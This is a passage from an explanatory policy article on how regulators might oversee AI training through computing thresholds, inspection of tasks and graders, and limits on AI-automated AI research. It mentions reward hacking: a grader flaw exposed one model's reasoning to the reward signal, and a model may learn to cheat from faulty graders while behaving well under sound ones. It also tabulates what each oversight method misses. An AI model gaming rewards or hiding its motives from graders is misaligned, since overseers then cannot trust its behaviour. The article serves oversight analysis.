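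Computing power still has two advantages for a regulator. Developers can estimate it before training starts, and a company that rents out chips can check the figure without seeing the model. Erben and colleagues discuss monitoring large computing clusters and protecting whistleblowers as ways to find undeclared training runs.

### Inspecting tasks and graders

An inspector who could examine a model's tasks and graders would learn much more about what training encourages. The inspector could try to get full marks without doing the tasks, and check whether the reward depends on something it shouldn't, such as the model's written reasoning.

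The inspector wouldn't need to check everything. If 5 per cent of the graders have a flaw that the inspector would recognise, a random sample of 60 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The error that exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the reward signal affected about 8 per cent of training episodes, so a random sample of 60 episodes would almost certainly have included an affected one. But if only one grader in 1,000 is faulty, the inspector needs to sample about 3,000 for the same 95 per cent chance, and one faulty grader may be enough to teach a model to cheat.

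European regulators already have some of the powers they would need. The AI Act requires developers to document their training process and data. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require changes and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could use these general powers to ask how graders work.

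The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Written questions work best when the regulator already knows what to ask. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a law that would give independent evaluators inside AI companies roughly the same access as employees. These evaluators could notice problems that the company had missed or left out of its reports.

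Even these evaluators would struggle to keep up with a system that writes new tasks every day. They would have to examine how it generates and checks tasks, because a list of approved tasks would soon be out of date. They would also need to test the model itself, because even a reward-seeking model behaves well when its grader is sound.

### Slowing down AI research by AI

Companies could also limit how much they use AI to develop better AI. This is becoming urgent. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimates that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

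On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. The company is also moving more than 100 technical employees to areas such as alignment, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He also said that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

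The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, expects these measures to have a small effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, because research continues in the meantime. He thinks this estimate may be slightly too low. The 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept it up as progress accelerated. It would then postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four.

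*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A pause of that length may set Anthropic back considerably in its race with other companies but hardly change when dangerous AI arrives.

A waiting period before using a new model delays research by less than the full wait, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the last one did, researchers using the old model for 14 days get as much done as they would in 9.3 days with the new one. The rule therefore delays research by 4.7 days per generation, or 28 days over six generations.

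Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic's offer with slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Amodei proposes a longer, legally required wait, initially 60 to 90 days. But his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about four months.

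In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. It has not become law. In November, Casar said that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) was a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*.

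A narrower ban would have to define what it forbids. Amodei points out that companies have used AI for years to write data filters and speed up calculations on their chips, but no system yet builds its successor without human involvement. Banning all use of AI in AI development would stop ordinary engineering, while banning only full automation would let companies comply by having people approve each step without understanding it. Companies could also describe work on capabilities as safety research, since a better way to train a model to follow instructions can serve both purposes.

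Lifland favours capping the computing power that companies may use for AI research. A cap avoids some arguments about each project's purpose, though someone still has to separate computing used for research from computing used to serve customers. He also expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, so a national limit would probably need an international agreement.

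### What each method can and can't detect

| Method | What it can detect or limit | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training text | Knowledge that comes from documents | Search results, deduction, experiments, skills learned through practice |
| Computing thresholds | Large training runs, including most self-made data | Small or undeclared runs, efficiency gains, longer reasoning at the time of use |
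| Inspecting tasks and graders | Faulty rewards and risky training practices | Rare flaws, undeclared tasks, motives that a sound grader doesn't reveal |
| Limits on AI research by AI | Use of the newest models inside a company | Research with older models, mislabelled projects, companies in other countries |

Developers can filter text on their own, but the other methods work better together. Inspectors can use computing records to find where a large training run took place, then examine what the run rewarded. They could also check which models proposed and carried out the research, because the total number of operations doesn't show this.

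The EU's counting rules don't yet fit automated research well. They exclude experiments that improve a model only through "lessons learnt by humans". It is unclear whether that exclusion still applies when AI agents run the experiments and apply the results themselves. Regulators also depend heavily on the companies for information about their training runs. A cloud provider can report a customer's unusually large run, but a company that owns its data centres keeps the records itself.
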